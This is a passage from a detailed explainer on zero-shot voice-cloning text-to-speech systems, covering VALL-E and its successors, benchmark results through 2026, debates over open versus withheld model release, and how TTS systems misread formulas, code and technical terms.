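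VALL-E got more words wrong than the human readers did, with a word error rate (WER) of 5.9% against 2.2% for real speech. The recogniser's mistakes account for the 2.2%, so VALL-E probably caused the remaining 3.7 percentage points or so. In a second test, VALL-E continued a real recording after its first three seconds, and the WER fell to 3.8%. Much of that improvement comes from those three seconds of real audio, which the recogniser also transcribed. If a seven-second clip had a WER of 2.2% for the first three seconds and 5.9% for the other four, the average would be 4.3%.

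The similarity scores also need careful interpretation, because Wang and colleagues compared VALL-E's output with a version of the voice prompt that had passed through EnCodec, not with the original recording, so both carried the codec's distortions. *Voicebox* (2023) points out that such scores aren't comparable between systems that rebuild their audio in different ways, and recommends comparing with the original.

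### Results on speakers with varied accents

VCTK was a harder test, since its speakers have a range of accents that the audiobooks mostly lack. It was also an uneven one. YourTTS had trained on 97 of the 108 speakers and VALL-E on none. Wang and colleagues measured speaker similarity with prompts of three lengths, for everyone and for the 11 speakers new to both systems:

| | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
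|---|---|---|---|
| **All 108 speakers** | | | |
| YourTTS | 0.357 | 0.377 | 0.394 |
| VALL-E | 0.382 | 0.423 | 0.484 |
| Real speech | 0.546 | 0.591 | 0.620 |
| **11 speakers new to both** | | | |
| YourTTS | 0.331 | 0.337 | 0.344 |
| VALL-E | 0.389 | 0.380 | 0.414 |
| Real speech | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.586 |

VALL-E scored higher in every column, even though the other system had trained on most of the voices. Wang and colleagues write that its lead grows when neither system has trained on the speakers. That is true for three-second prompts, where the lead is 0.058, compared with 0.025 for all speakers. At five and ten seconds the lead is slightly smaller than for all speakers, and with only 11 people neither difference means much.

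Across all 108 speakers, VALL-E copied voices clearly better from ten seconds of speech than from three by this measure. But when Chen and colleagues gave their retrained VALL-E ten seconds instead of three, similarity rose from 0.430 to 0.533 while the word error rate also rose, from 2.4% to 5.8%. Listeners' similarity ratings fell from 4.32 to 3.50, though with a wide margin of error at ten seconds (±0.49). Chen and colleagues suggest that a long prompt makes the sequence harder to model and disrupts the alignment between text and audio.

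Wang and colleagues ran a listening test with three-second prompts from 60 VCTK speakers, 49 of whom were in YourTTS's training data. VALL-E scored 3.81 for similarity, YourTTS 3.70 and real speech 4.29. VALL-E fell 0.48 points short of real speech, four times its shortfall on LibriSpeech. In naturalness, VALL-E beat YourTTS by 0.23 and the real recordings by 0.04, though the 0.04 difference is not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues attribute this result to VCTK's short sentences and the noise in some of its real recordings, so it doesn't show that VALL-E generally sounds as natural as a person.

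### Where the voice comes from

Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the input to see what each contributed. When they removed the voice prompt from the sequential model but kept it in the parallel model, speaker similarity fell from 0.585 to 0.236, while the WER stayed at 5.9%. So in this experiment the prompt supplied the voice and had no measurable effect on the words. The result also shows that a parallel model can't correct a first column in the wrong voice, because its tokens only refine that column.

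They tested the parallel model separately by giving it the first column of a real recording and varying the rest of its input:

| Input besides the real first column | WER | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.6% | 0.518 |
| Phonemes | 3.0% | 0.541 |
| Phonemes and voice prompt | 2.8% | 0.732 |

A real first column carries much of the voice, giving a similarity of 0.541 without a prompt. Adding the prompt supplies most of the rest, and the result comes close to real speech, which has a word error rate of 2.2% and a similarity of 0.754. When the sequential model generates the first column itself, the scores are 5.9% and 0.585. Most of VALL-E's wrong words and most of its loss of likeness therefore arise in the sequential model.

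The roles of the text and the voice prompt overlap somewhat. In VALL-E 2, removing the prompt from the sequential model lowered similarity from 0.639 to 0.169 and raised the WER from 1.9% to 2.8%. Chen and colleagues think the prompt also helps the model get the words right, because it narrows the ways a speaker could say a sentence. Removing the prompt from only the parallel model lowered similarity to 0.385. Removing the text from the parallel model raised the WER to 10.0%, so the finer tokens affect how clear the words are.

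Once a system has generated a long stretch in the right voice, it could in principle continue from its own speech without the prompt. Lim, Woo and Kim (2026), in *Speaking Longer Than Learned*, tested this with VoXtream2, a recent system that also predicts codec tokens. After 30 seconds, they blocked its attention to the voice prompt but left it at least 16 seconds of its own output. Similarity dropped from 0.73 to 0.23 within the next ten seconds and didn't recover. They tested only eight recordings, but the large drop suggests that the system relies on the original recording for the voice as long as it speaks.

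### Emotion and room sound

Training a model to continue a recording doesn't require it to separate the speaker's voice from everything else in the recording. Wang and colleagues took prompts from EmoV-DB, a collection of speech acted in five emotions, and report that VALL-E kept the emotion even though they hadn't trained it on emotional speech. Microsoft's sample page has five versions of the sentence "We have to reduce the number of plastic bags", made from prompts that sound angry, sleepy, neutral, amused and disgusted. The sentence itself doesn't suggest any of these tones except the neutral one, so the emotion must come from the prompt.

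VALL-E also copied the echo in a prompt, whereas YourTTS produced clean speech. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to the training data. VALL-E was trained on recordings from many acoustic conditions, so it could learn that the sound of the room stays the same within a recording. A system trained on less varied data mostly learns to produce clean audio.

The evidence for both effects is a small set of samples. Wang and colleagues published no listener ratings or measurements of how often the emotion or the echo carries over. Copying a noisy prompt may also worsen VALL-E's other scores. *Voicebox* notes that noisier or more expressive speech is harder for a recogniser to transcribe, which raises the WER even if the speech is good.

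### Accents, reading style and lost words

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that 60,000 hours of audiobooks don't cover everyone's voice, and they take the weaker VCTK results as a sign that accented speakers in particular are missing. Most of the training speech is read aloud, so VALL-E had few examples of conversational speech. The researchers expected larger models and more data to "almost" solve zero-shot TTS.

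The VALL-E paper also reports that some words come out unclear, go missing or occur twice. At each step, the sequential model's attention heads pick out the phonemes to pronounce next. They should move through the text from left to right, but nothing in the design forces them to. In "the cat sat on the mat and the dog sat on the rug", "sat on the" occurs twice. If attention slips from the first occurrence to the second, the model skips seven words and produces "the cat sat on the rug". A slip in the other direction repeats those words. Earlier transformer-based TTS systems had the same problem, which their developers addressed by restricting the attention or abandoning token-by-token prediction.

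Better systems have made such errors rare in most speech, but not in very long texts. Lim and colleagues tested two 2026 models on 281 audiobook recordings of up to four minutes. The WER was 1.59% for Qwen3-TTS and 1.77% for MOSS-TTS, compared with 1.86% for the human readers. *Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech* (2026) tested a smaller version of Qwen3-TTS more harshly, generating every text ten times and counting only the worst attempt. The WER was 5.4% for texts under 500 words and 35.2% for texts over 1,500 words. Most of the difference came from skips of at least ten words and long runs of wrong or invented words. Some of the model's attention heads stayed closely aligned with the text in good readings but not in bad ones. *AlignDPO* (2026) likewise attributes the skips, repetitions and run-ons of current VALL-E-like models to unconstrained attention.

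The voice can drift in long readings even when the words are right. In tests by Lim and colleagues, Qwen3-TTS's similarity to the prompt fell from 0.780 in the first 30 seconds to 0.560 after three minutes. MOSS-TTS fell from 0.757 to 0.679, and the human readers from 0.849 to 0.826.

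## From VALL-E to the systems of 2026, and who could use them

Microsoft's researchers followed VALL-E with VALL-E X, which added a language marker so that the model could also speak in a language other than that of the voice prompt. VALL-E's random draws still made it unreliable, and it needed 75 sequential steps for every second of speech. VALL-E 2, which Chen and colleagues presented in June 2024, addressed both problems.

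### Drawing tokens without getting stuck

VALL-E draws each token in the first column in proportion to its probability, so an unlikely token sometimes comes up. If implausible codebook entries together had a 2% chance of being drawn at each step, about 15 of the 750 draws in ten seconds of speech would give an implausible token, and each of those could spoil a word. Text models usually avoid this with nucleus sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen limit and draws only from those. With a low limit, though, VALL-E can fall into the same endless silence as when it always takes the most likely token.

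VALL-E 2 combines the two methods in what Chen and colleagues call repetition-aware sampling:

1. Draw a token by nucleus sampling.
2. Count how often that token occurs among the preceding ten, and divide by ten.
3. If the result is above 0.1, discard the token and draw a new one from the full distribution.

If the silent token has a probability of 0.9 at every step of a pause and the nucleus limit is 0.5, that token alone exceeds the limit, so nucleus sampling always picks it.

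| Step in the pause | Silent tokens among the last ten | Ratio | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0 | The model keeps the silent token |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | It keeps the token, since 0.1 is not above the threshold |
| 3 | 2 | 0.2 | It draws again from all the tokens |

The new draw in step 3 gives silence again with probability 0.9 and something else with probability 0.1. This repeats at every later step until the pause ends, after an average of twelve tokens (0.16 seconds), whereas with nucleus sampling alone it would never end.

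The change adds almost no computation, and its effect is easy to isolate because both systems used the same trained networks. On LibriSpeech, the new sampling cut the word error rate (WER) from 3.1% to 1.5%, while speaker similarity rose only from 0.633 to 0.643. On VCTK with three-second prompts, the WER fell from 2.4% to 0.9%. Many of VALL-E's wrong words therefore came from unlucky draws from networks that could already produce the right ones. When both systems made five attempts per sentence and kept the best, their WERs were nearly equal (0.8% against 0.7%).

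### Two tokens per step

The second change shortens the sequence. VALL-E 2 can divide the first column into groups of two, four or eight tokens and treat each group as one item. For pairs, the model joins the vectors of two neighbouring tokens, compresses them into one, and predicts the next two tokens together at each step. Ten seconds of speech then needs 375 steps instead of 750, and "I must do something about it" needs 68 instead of the 136 that VALL-E took with the end marker.

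| Tokens per group | Steps for ten seconds | WER | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | 1.5% | 0.643 |
| 2 | 375 | 1.5% | 0.635 |
| 4 | 188 | 2.2% | 0.615 |
| 8 | 94 | 4.2% | 0.566 |

Grouping tokens in pairs barely worsens the results on these measures, but larger groups worsen them more. The model computes the probabilities for all tokens in a group from the same internal state, so it has to predict more of the sound at once as the group grows.

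Shorter sequences also help with long prompts, which had made VALL-E less accurate. Grouping codes in pairs lowered VALL-E 2's word error rate from 3.3% to 2.3% with ten-second prompts from VCTK speakers, but raised it from 0.9% to 1.5% with three-second prompts.

### The claim of human parity

Chen and colleagues call VALL-E 2 the first zero-shot system to reach human parity. By this they mean that it does better than real recordings on word errors, listeners' ratings of similarity (SMOS) and listeners' comparisons of naturalness (CMOS). They limit the claim to LibriSpeech and VCTK, two datasets of people reading short passages aloud.

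The LibriSpeech listening test used 40 sentences, one per speaker, and 20 raters:

| | SMOS | CMOS against real speech |
|---|---|---|
| Real speech | 4.13 (±0.32) | 0 |
| VALL-E, retrained | 4.45 (±0.28) | −0.268 |
| VALL-E 2 | 4.61 (±0.19) | +0.033 |
| VALL-E 2 with pairs | 4.51 (±0.26) | −0.167 |

A CMOS of +0.033 is tiny on a scale from −3 to 3. If all 20 raters had compared all 40 sentences, their 800 scores would add up to a lead of only about 26 points out of a possible 2,400. The paper gives no margin of error for this score, so the test shows that listeners had no clear preference. That is remarkable for a cloned voice, but it doesn't establish that cloned and real speech are equally natural. The result also applies only to the version without grouping, as the faster version with pairs scored below real speech.

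In the similarity ratings (SMOS), listeners rated VALL-E 2 as more similar to the target speaker than the speaker's own recordings. They did the same for the older VALL-E, even though they found it less natural. Nobody can sound more like a person than that person does, so the rating must partly measure something else. Listeners compared each clip with the voice prompt. A clone copies the prompt's pace, pitch and distance from the microphone, while another real recording of the speaker may differ in all three. SMOS therefore measures likeness to the prompt recording, and a system doesn't have to match the score for real speech to pass for the speaker.

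The ratings also vary a lot from test to test. When Wang and colleagues tested the original VALL-E on LibriSpeech, real speech scored 0.12 points higher than VALL-E. In the table above, VALL-E scores 0.32 higher than real speech. In a third test, by Han and colleagues, real speech scored 0.34 higher, at 4.18 to VALL-E's 3.84. Han and colleagues had trained their VALL-E on only 960 hours of speech, which may explain its low score. But the score for real speech, which involves no model, also varied across the three tests, from 4.13 to 4.5.

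On VCTK, VALL-E 2 scored 4.42 for similarity with three-second prompts, compared with 4.47 for real speech. With ten-second prompts, VALL-E 2 fell to 3.95 while real speech rose to 4.74, so a longer prompt helped listeners recognise the real speaker but made the clone less similar. VALL-E 2 scored higher than the real recordings for naturalness at every prompt length, but so did the retrained VALL-E, which suggests that VCTK's recordings are easy to beat on naturalness.

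The definition of parity also leaves out the automatic similarity score. On LibriSpeech, VALL-E 2 scored 0.643 and real speech 0.779. The results support the narrower claim that listeners had trouble telling short synthetic clips of read speech from real recordings.

### Keeping the place in the text

Repetition-aware sampling makes bad draws rarer, but VALL-E 2 doesn't force the model to read the text in order. VALL-E R, which Han and colleagues also presented in 2024, does. Its sequential model keeps a pointer to the phoneme it is pronouncing. At each step it randomly stays on that phoneme or moves to the next one, with probabilities that the network computes. For instance, if the probability of staying on a vowel is 0.8 at each step, the vowel lasts five steps on average.

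The pointer can't jump or go back. In "the cat sat on the mat and the dog sat on the rug", the model can't skip from the first "sat on the" to the second, and it can't finish before it has reached every phoneme. When trained on the same data, VALL-E R had a WER of 3.2% and VALL-E 5.5%. Naturalness hardly changed (+0.07).

VALL-E R also takes 375 steps for ten seconds of speech, because its codec uses the same first token for each pair of neighbouring frames. The whole process took 3.7 seconds on the researchers' hardware, compared with 10.3 seconds for VALL-E, which was slightly slower than real time.

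The pointer makes the training data harder to prepare because each phoneme needs a start and end time, which Han and colleagues got from alignment software. Chen and colleagues object that this software makes mistakes and complicates training on more data. VALL-E 2 needs only recordings and transcripts.

### Flow matching

Other developers gave up predicting tokens one at a time. Flow matching starts with random numbers and moves them towards speech in a few steps. To train the network, developers take the numbers *z* that represent a real recording and some random noise *ε*, and mix them:

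*z*ₜ = (1 − *t*) *ε* + *t* *z*

At *t* = 0 the mixture is pure noise and at *t* = 1 it is the recording. The network receives the mixture and learns to predict the direction from noise to speech, *z* − *ε*. For example, if a single number starts at −1 and should end at 3, the direction is 4, and four steps, each covering a quarter of the distance, take it through 0, 1 and 2 to 3. A real system doesn't have the end point, so it predicts the direction from the text, the voice prompt and the current mixture, and corrects the prediction at every step.

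Voicebox and F5-TTS generate a whole utterance at once in this way. They can't lose their place in a sequence of tokens, but they must set the length of the speech in advance, and playback can't start until the whole utterance is ready. *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) therefore considers this approach well suited to dubbing and similar offline work, and sequential models better for conversation.

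The dots.tts system combines the two. A language model works through the speech in order, and at each step a flow-matching network produces the next 0.16 seconds as unrounded vectors. Ten seconds of speech take 63 sequential steps, though each includes ten small flow-matching steps. As in other systems that use vectors, small errors add up in long readings. To counter this, the dots.tts team gave the language model only a summary of the preceding speech, without its fine acoustic detail, and trained the flow-matching network to recover from its own errors.

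Training sets have also grown. The one for dots.tts contains 1.5 million hours of audio, 25 times as much as VALL-E's.

### Scores on Seed-TTS-Eval in 2026

Developers now mostly compare systems on Seed-TTS-Eval, a ByteDance benchmark with English sentences, Chinese sentences and a hard subset in Chinese. For Chinese, it uses the character error rate, which counts wrong characters instead of wrong words. Most scores in the table come from *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (Yafeng Chen, Boya Dong and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system from the Chinese retailer JD.com. Each cell gives the error rate, then the speaker similarity.

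| | English | Chinese | Hard Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 2.14%, 0.734 | 1.26%, 0.755 | – |
| Seed-TTS (2024) | 2.25%, 0.762 | 1.12%, 0.796 | 7.59%, 0.776 |
| Qwen3-TTS | 1.23%, 0.717 | 1.22%, 0.770 | 6.76%, 0.748 |
| dots.tts | 1.30%, 0.771 | 0.94%, 0.810 | 6.60%, 0.795 |
| FireRedTTS3 | 1.64%, 0.772 | 1.01%, 0.809 | 6.50%, 0.784 |
| JoyAI-Voice 2.0 | 1.27%, 0.739 | 0.74%, 0.771 | 5.53%, 0.734 |

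Qwen3-TTS uses tokens and the other three 2026 systems use vectors. The recogniser has a lower error rate on speech from all four than on the real recordings. Most of them also have higher similarity scores than real speech, as VALL-E 2 did in its listening test, probably for the same reason.

Little room for improvement remains on the two easier sets. *Iterate to Differentiate* (2026) and *Tenlai-TTS 2.0* both warn that the standard scores no longer separate the best systems well. The hard subset still separates them. JoyAI-Voice 2.0 has the lowest average error rate, 2.51% against 2.95% for dots.tts, and about four-fifths of that lead comes from the hard subset. *TTSonic*, published in November 2026, reports a similar error rate of 5.64% on the hard subset.

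Very small models do much worse on hard text. *M5-TTS* (2026) reports error rates of 17.5% for its own compact model and 15.8% for another, MOSS-TTS-Nano. The gap is smaller in ordinary English. Pocket TTS has 100 million parameters, fewer than either of VALL-E's two transformers. The same paper lists its WER as 1.86%, but its similarity score is only 0.47.

Small differences in the table mean little, because different teams can report different scores for the same model. The dots.tts team reports an English WER of 1.34% for its model before the final training stage, but Shen and colleagues, who developed FireRedTTS3 at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, list it at 1.80%. The model's average error rate over the three sets is 2.92% with the first figure and 3.14% with the second, so the choice of figure determines whether it ranks ahead of FireRedTTS3, which averages 3.04%.

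Systems with similar error rates on short sentences can also differ widely on longer texts. In *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had several systems read English texts averaging 358 words in one go. The WER was 29.2% for dots.tts, 4.8% for Qwen3-TTS and 3.2% for VoxCPM2, another system that uses vectors. On the short English sentences, dots.tts had been more accurate than VoxCPM2 (1.30% against 1.84%). The table of short-sentence results would therefore mislead anyone choosing a system for lessons or audiobooks, unless they split the text into short pieces first.

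### Measures that disagree

Xiang and colleagues scored similarity with two speaker-recognition models, WavLM, which Seed-TTS-Eval normally uses, and ERes2Net. The two often ranked the systems differently. On the English sentences:

| | WavLM | ERes2Net |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat-AudioDiT | 0.786 | 0.771 |
| dots.tts | 0.771 | 0.792 |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS | 0.762 | 0.815 |
| VoxCPM2 | 0.753 | 0.725 |
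| CosyVoice 3 | 0.720 | 0.789 |

LongCat-AudioDiT ranks first with WavLM and fourth with ERes2Net. CosyVoice 3 ranks last with WavLM but ahead of LongCat-AudioDiT and VoxCPM2 with ERes2Net. Xiang and colleagues conclude that WavLM and ERes2Net capture different aspects of a voice. Their own system ranks first only with ERes2Net, so they had an interest in reporting both results.

Listeners can settle such disagreements, and they don't always agree with the standard model. *CaDiS* (2026) compares systems for voice conversion, which changes the voice in an existing recording. Among the systems that work in real time, MeanVC-2 ranked first by WavLM's scores but last by another recognition model's scores and according to listeners. In *Voxtral TTS* (2026), the faster of two models from the voice company ElevenLabs did better on most automatic measures, but people preferred the other.

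Developers now also train models directly on these scores, which makes the scores less trustworthy as tests. In the last training stage of JoyAI-Voice 2.0, the model generated several versions of each sentence and was rewarded for low word error rates and high speaker similarity. It has the lowest average error rate of the systems in the table, but its similarity scores are unremarkable. Xiang and colleagues found that speech consistently became less natural and expressive as they pushed error rates lower, so they did not push the rate as low as they could.

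### What Microsoft withheld and what it released

Microsoft never offered VALL-E 2 to the public. Chen and colleagues describe it as purely a research project, with no plans to put it into a product or widen access. They note that people could use it to fool voice identification or impersonate a speaker, and write that any system for real-world use should check that the speaker has consented and include a detector for the speech it generates. Han and colleagues say nearly the same about VALL-E R.

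The press turned this into a stronger claim. The OECD's *Microsoft's VALL-E 2 AI Voice Cloning Raises Security Concerns*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, collects headlines from July 2024 that call the system "too dangerous" to release. The entry's machine-written summary attributes this view to the developers. The paper names the risks but doesn't give them as the reason for keeping the model private.

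A year later Microsoft took the opposite course with VibeVoice, which can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between four speakers. According to the project's page, *VibeVoice* (2025), Microsoft released the system on 25 August 2025 and removed the TTS code on 5 September, after finding people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". The page doesn't describe those uses or say how many there were, so it gives little evidence of how much harm the release did.

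It does show how hard it is to take a release back. Removing the code from Microsoft's page did not affect the copies people had already downloaded, and the trained parameters remained available. In May 2026 the page still linked to the 1.5-billion-parameter TTS model, and only the link to an online demonstration was disabled. By then Microsoft had released a smaller real-time version with a set of ready-made voices.

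Other developers have released cloning systems without similar reservations. In 2026 the dots.tts team published its code and trained models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, citing reproducible research and practical deployment. Shen and colleagues published the code and trained models for FireRedTTS3. Xiang and colleagues list Qwen3-TTS, VoxCPM2, CosyVoice 3 and LongCat-AudioDiT as open models.

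### What withholding a model achieves

Withholding VALL-E 2 kept one trained model from the public, but the paper describes the design, the sampling rule and its settings. The training recordings come from public audiobooks, and the codec and the decoder are open software. Chen and colleagues trained the model on 16 GPUs of a type already several years old, and found that 10,000 hours of speech worked nearly as well as 50,000 for audiobook voices. A competent team with a modest budget could probably have built something similar.

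Withholding a system can still delay misuse, because building one takes skill and months of work, while running a published one takes an afternoon. In the meantime, banks can stop relying on voice checks and researchers can work on detectors. It is hard to say how much of a delay Microsoft achieved, because nobody outside the company could test VALL-E 2 against the open models that followed. It was at most about two years, since by 2026 open systems could copy a voice from a few seconds of speech, and speech recognizers made fewer errors on the copies than on real recordings.

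For the same reason, withdrawing a model of ordinary quality now achieves little. On Seed-TTS-Eval, VibeVoice has an English WER of 3.04% and a similarity of 0.689, both worse than the scores of dots.tts. Its strength is long conversations, which a fraudster imitating one person on the phone doesn't need. An open model adds to the danger mainly when it can do something existing ones can't, such as copying a voice from a much worse recording.

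Commercial services don't have a clear lead in cloning quality either, which limits what their restrictions can prevent. Xiang and colleagues tested several systems on a set of difficult English sentences, and the ERes2Net similarity scores were 0.489 for ElevenLabs v3, 0.721 for the Chinese company MiniMax's service, and 0.760 for dots.tts. These scores have the weaknesses described above, but the choice of measure alone is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between ElevenLabs and dots.tts. An impersonator can therefore avoid a service that requires proof of consent without getting a worse clone.

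The best argument against open release is that the developer permanently loses control of the model. A company that runs a cloning service can ask for consent, keep records, block a customer and fix a fault for everyone at once. It can do none of this once people run the model on their own computers. For example, *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies a cloning model released for research, urges anyone building products with the model to consider watermarks, consent checks and restrictions on use. Honest developers may follow that advice, but the main risk comes from dishonest users, who can ignore it.

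A model adapted from another can inherit some of its safeguards. *BanglaBox* (2026) describes a voice-cloning system for Bangla that was adapted from an existing model and inherited its inaudible watermark. This works as long as people use the software as supplied, but someone who controls the code can usually remove a step that marks the finished audio.

Open release also has benefits. BanglaBox's developers could serve a language that large companies often neglect because they didn't have to start from nothing. Open models also let outsiders check developers' claims. Xiang and colleagues could show that the two similarity measures disagree because they could run their competitors' systems, and Shen and colleagues could publish a second figure for dots.tts. Detection researchers also need samples from current models. When a model runs locally, the private documents it reads aloud and the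 recordings of a learner's voice can stay on the user's own device.

Keeping a voice-cloning model in the laboratory denies it to the people it could help most. Chen and colleagues suggest that VALL-E 2 could give speech to people with aphasia, who have lost language abilities through brain damage, or with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually takes away the ability to speak. A service with consent checks could help them without releasing the model itself.

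On balance, the case for withholding a model is good if it is clearly better than what is already available, but weak if it only matches it. For a model that only matches existing ones, the choice between open and closed matters less than whether banks, families and employers still accept a familiar voice as proof of identity. Controls on commercial services, such as refusing to clone a voice without permission, are still worthwhile because they stop many people who would misuse a website but won't install and run a model themselves.

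## Reading formulas, code and technical terms aloud

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested speech models as scientific voice assistants in *S³-Bench*. They asked one system how many structural isomers C8H18 has, meaning how many ways its atoms can be connected. The system wrote the right answer, 18, but in a transcript of its speech the formula came out as "C dash C fifth C one O". The voice was Qwen3-TTS, which rarely gets a word wrong on the ordinary English sentences of Seed-TTS-Eval. The written formula used subscripts, which help a reader but have no pronunciation.

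### From symbols to words, and from words to sounds

Text normalization, the first step of text analysis, spells out numbers, symbols and abbreviations. The right words depend on context. *Neural Models of Text Normalization for Speech Applications* (2019) gives the example of 123, which is read as "one hundred twenty three" in "123 pages" but "one twenty three" in "123 King Ave". Some mistakes sound fluent, so a listener without the text has no reason to suspect them. *Transformer-based Models of Text Normalization for Speech Applications* (2022) mentions "50 ft" turning into "fifty inches".

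The second step, grapheme-to-phoneme conversion, turns the words into phonemes. According to *OLaPh* (2025), widely used programs combine a pronunciation dictionary with spelling rules. Technical terms are often missing from the dictionary, and the pronunciation of many abbreviations follows a field's conventions rather than spelling rules. Geneticists usually pronounce BRCA, the name of two genes linked to breast cancer, as "bracka", adding a vowel that isn't in the spelling. Liu and colleagues use BRCA as an example of this problem, but even they print a pronunciation closer to "bracks".

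VALL-E receives phonemes, so both steps happen before it starts. Many newer models take raw text and have to learn both from recordings. Either way, errors like these can occur:

| Written | Intended reading | Possible error | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ft | fifty feet | fifty inches | Normalization |
| 5 mS | five millisiemens | five milliseconds | Normalization |
| 2,2-dimethylhexane | two two dimethylhexane | twenty-two dimethylhexane | Normalization |
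| SEPT2 (a gene) | sept two | September second | Normalization |
| version 3.10 | three point ten | three point one | Normalization |
| x != y | x is not equal to y | x equals y | Normalization |
| sin t | sine t | "sin" as in wrongdoing | Grapheme-to-phoneme |

The last error occurred in tests reported in *Intelligibility of Text-to-Speech Systems for Mathematical Expressions* (Roychowdhury, Ranjani H.G. and colleagues, 2025). The middle five errors are illustrations.

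Code is especially difficult to read aloud because brackets, capitals and line breaks all carry meaning. In many programming languages, `a[i+1]` is the next item in a list and `a[i]+1` is the current item plus one. If the list is 10, 20, 30 and *i* points to the 10, `a[i+1]` is 20 and `a[i]+1` is 11. A voice that skips the brackets reads both as "a i plus one". Reading them as "the item after item i" and "one more than item i" makes the difference clear. Spelling out every character would also work, but few listeners could follow more than a line or two.

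### One formula, two meanings

The expectation of a random quantity *X*, written E[*X*], is its average weighted by probability. Suppose *X* is 1 or 3, each with probability one half. Then:

E[*X*²] = (1² + 3²) / 2 = 5

(E[*X*])² = ((1 + 3) / 2)² = 4

The difference, 1, is the variance of *X*, a measure of how widely its values spread. A simple normalizer might replace "E" with "E of" and "²" with "squared", and drop the brackets. Both expressions would then become "E of X squared", and the variance formula, E[*X*²] − (E[*X*])², would become "E of X squared minus E of X squared", which a listener would reasonably take to be zero.

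These two spoken forms keep the expressions apart:

- E[*X*²]: "the expectation of the square of X"
- (E[*X*])²: "the square of the expectation of X"

The word order here shows what belongs together, so the reading stays clear even in a flat voice. A lecturer might instead say "E of X, all squared" for the second expression, which also works. Relying on a pause alone is riskier, because the TTS system may not produce it.

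Researchers can overlook such ambiguities in their own examples. *MathReader* (Hyeon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that reads mathematical documents aloud. One sample formula is the sum of 1/*n* − 1/(*n* + 1) for *n* from 1 to 5. The system reads the terms as "1 over n minus 1 over n plus 1". A listener who takes the final "plus 1" as a separate term gets 1/*n* − 1/*n* + 1, which is always 1, and a total of 5 instead of 5/6.

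### How often current systems misread technical text

For the main part of S³-Bench, Liu and colleagues took 1,980 questions in ten scientific fields from 17 existing collections and put them to ten systems as speech. They transcribed each spoken answer and compared it with the text that the system had produced for the same answer. The resulting WER therefore measures how well a system reads, whether or not the answer is right. They also counted errors on technical terms, which they define as words that occur fewer than ten times in a large speech collection, and on abbreviations. Six of the systems show the range:

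| | WER | Terms wrong | Abbreviations wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash | 3.7% | 13.3% | 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 4.3% | 20.0% | 9.4% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 6.7% | 19.3% | 9.5% |
| Kimi-Audio | 20.3% | 47.5% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-TTS | 30.9% | 45.7% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 50.2% | 56.6% | 24.7% |

Qwen3-Omni answered more questions correctly than its predecessor, Qwen2.5-Omni, but was far less accurate at reading its answers aloud. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the text it writes, which is full of formatting and symbols that its speech component can't render. Among the models they could run themselves, answering correctly and reading accurately were almost uncorrelated.

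Qwen3-TTS also read the questions themselves. Before synthesis, the researchers replaced difficult abbreviations and symbols with spellings that the model would pronounce correctly, and checked doubtful cases against videos and reference works. They regenerated faulty recordings and discarded the ones they couldn't fix. Of the final recordings, 99% were clear and correctly pronounced. Discarding recordings raised this figure, so it isn't directly comparable with the 30.9% WER in the table, but the model can evidently pronounce most scientific language when the text is prepared this way.

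Xiang and colleagues tested what happens when nobody prepares the text. They gave six voice-cloning models 1,375 Chinese and English test cases with raw numbers, codes and formulas. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, compared a transcript of each reading with a list of acceptable readings written by people, and judged only the expression in question. The English results, next to each model's WER on ordinary sentences, were:

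| | Ordinary WER | All expressions correct | Numbers and dates | Codes and versions | Formulas and units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS | 1.54% | 65.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-TTS | 1.24% | 60.5% | 78.7% | 47.1% | 44.1% |
| CosyVoice 3 | 2.21% | 54.2% | 70.2% | 37.4% | 32.2% |
| VoxCPM2 | 1.84% | 48.6% | 61.8% | 42.0% | 25.2% |
| dots.tts | 1.30% | 46.9% | 67.7% | 31.0% | 27.5% |
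| LongCat-AudioDiT | 1.50% | 7.4% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 2.8% |

Accuracy on ordinary sentences doesn't predict accuracy on technical ones. LongCat-AudioDiT is third best on ordinary sentences but nearly useless on technical ones, perhaps because its developers expect users to normalize the text first. Xiang and colleagues designed this test and trained their own model, Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS, on numbers, symbols and typeset mathematics, but the model still misread more than half of the formulas and units.

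Commercial products have the same weakness when reading ordinary news. *CN-NewsTTS Bench* (Luo, 2026) tested seven Chinese products on raw news text containing sports scores, model names, units and similar items. The best product read 87.9% of these items correctly, and several read fewer than 60% correctly.

### What listeners understand of spoken mathematics

A reading can contain all the right words and still fail to convey the formula. Roychowdhury and colleagues tested this with 120 expressions in LaTeX, the typesetting code that most mathematicians use. None of the five TTS systems they tried could read the code, so they had a language model write out each expression in words for the systems to speak. The 49 listeners, all with a background in science or engineering, wrote down the formula they had heard. They could slow a clip down and replay it as often as they liked.

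| Type of expression | Formulas written down correctly, worst to best system |
|---|---|
| Plain arithmetic | 98–100% |
| Basic algebra | 33–71% |
| Fractions | 48–67% |
| Roots and trigonometry | 29–65% |
| Calculus | 19–60% |
| Sums | 40–58% |
| Advanced algebra | 33–52% |
| Matrices | 17–29% |

When human experts recorded the formulas, listeners got 34 of 35 right, though this smaller set had no matrices. The experts also chose their own words, so their advantage isn't only due to voice. For (*a*² − *b*²)/*a*, most said something like "a squared minus b squared, whole divided by a", with pauses between the parts. Without such cues, some listeners wrote *a*² − *b*²/*a*. Listeners could also mistake *b*√2 for *b*²√2 when a system paused between "square" and "root".

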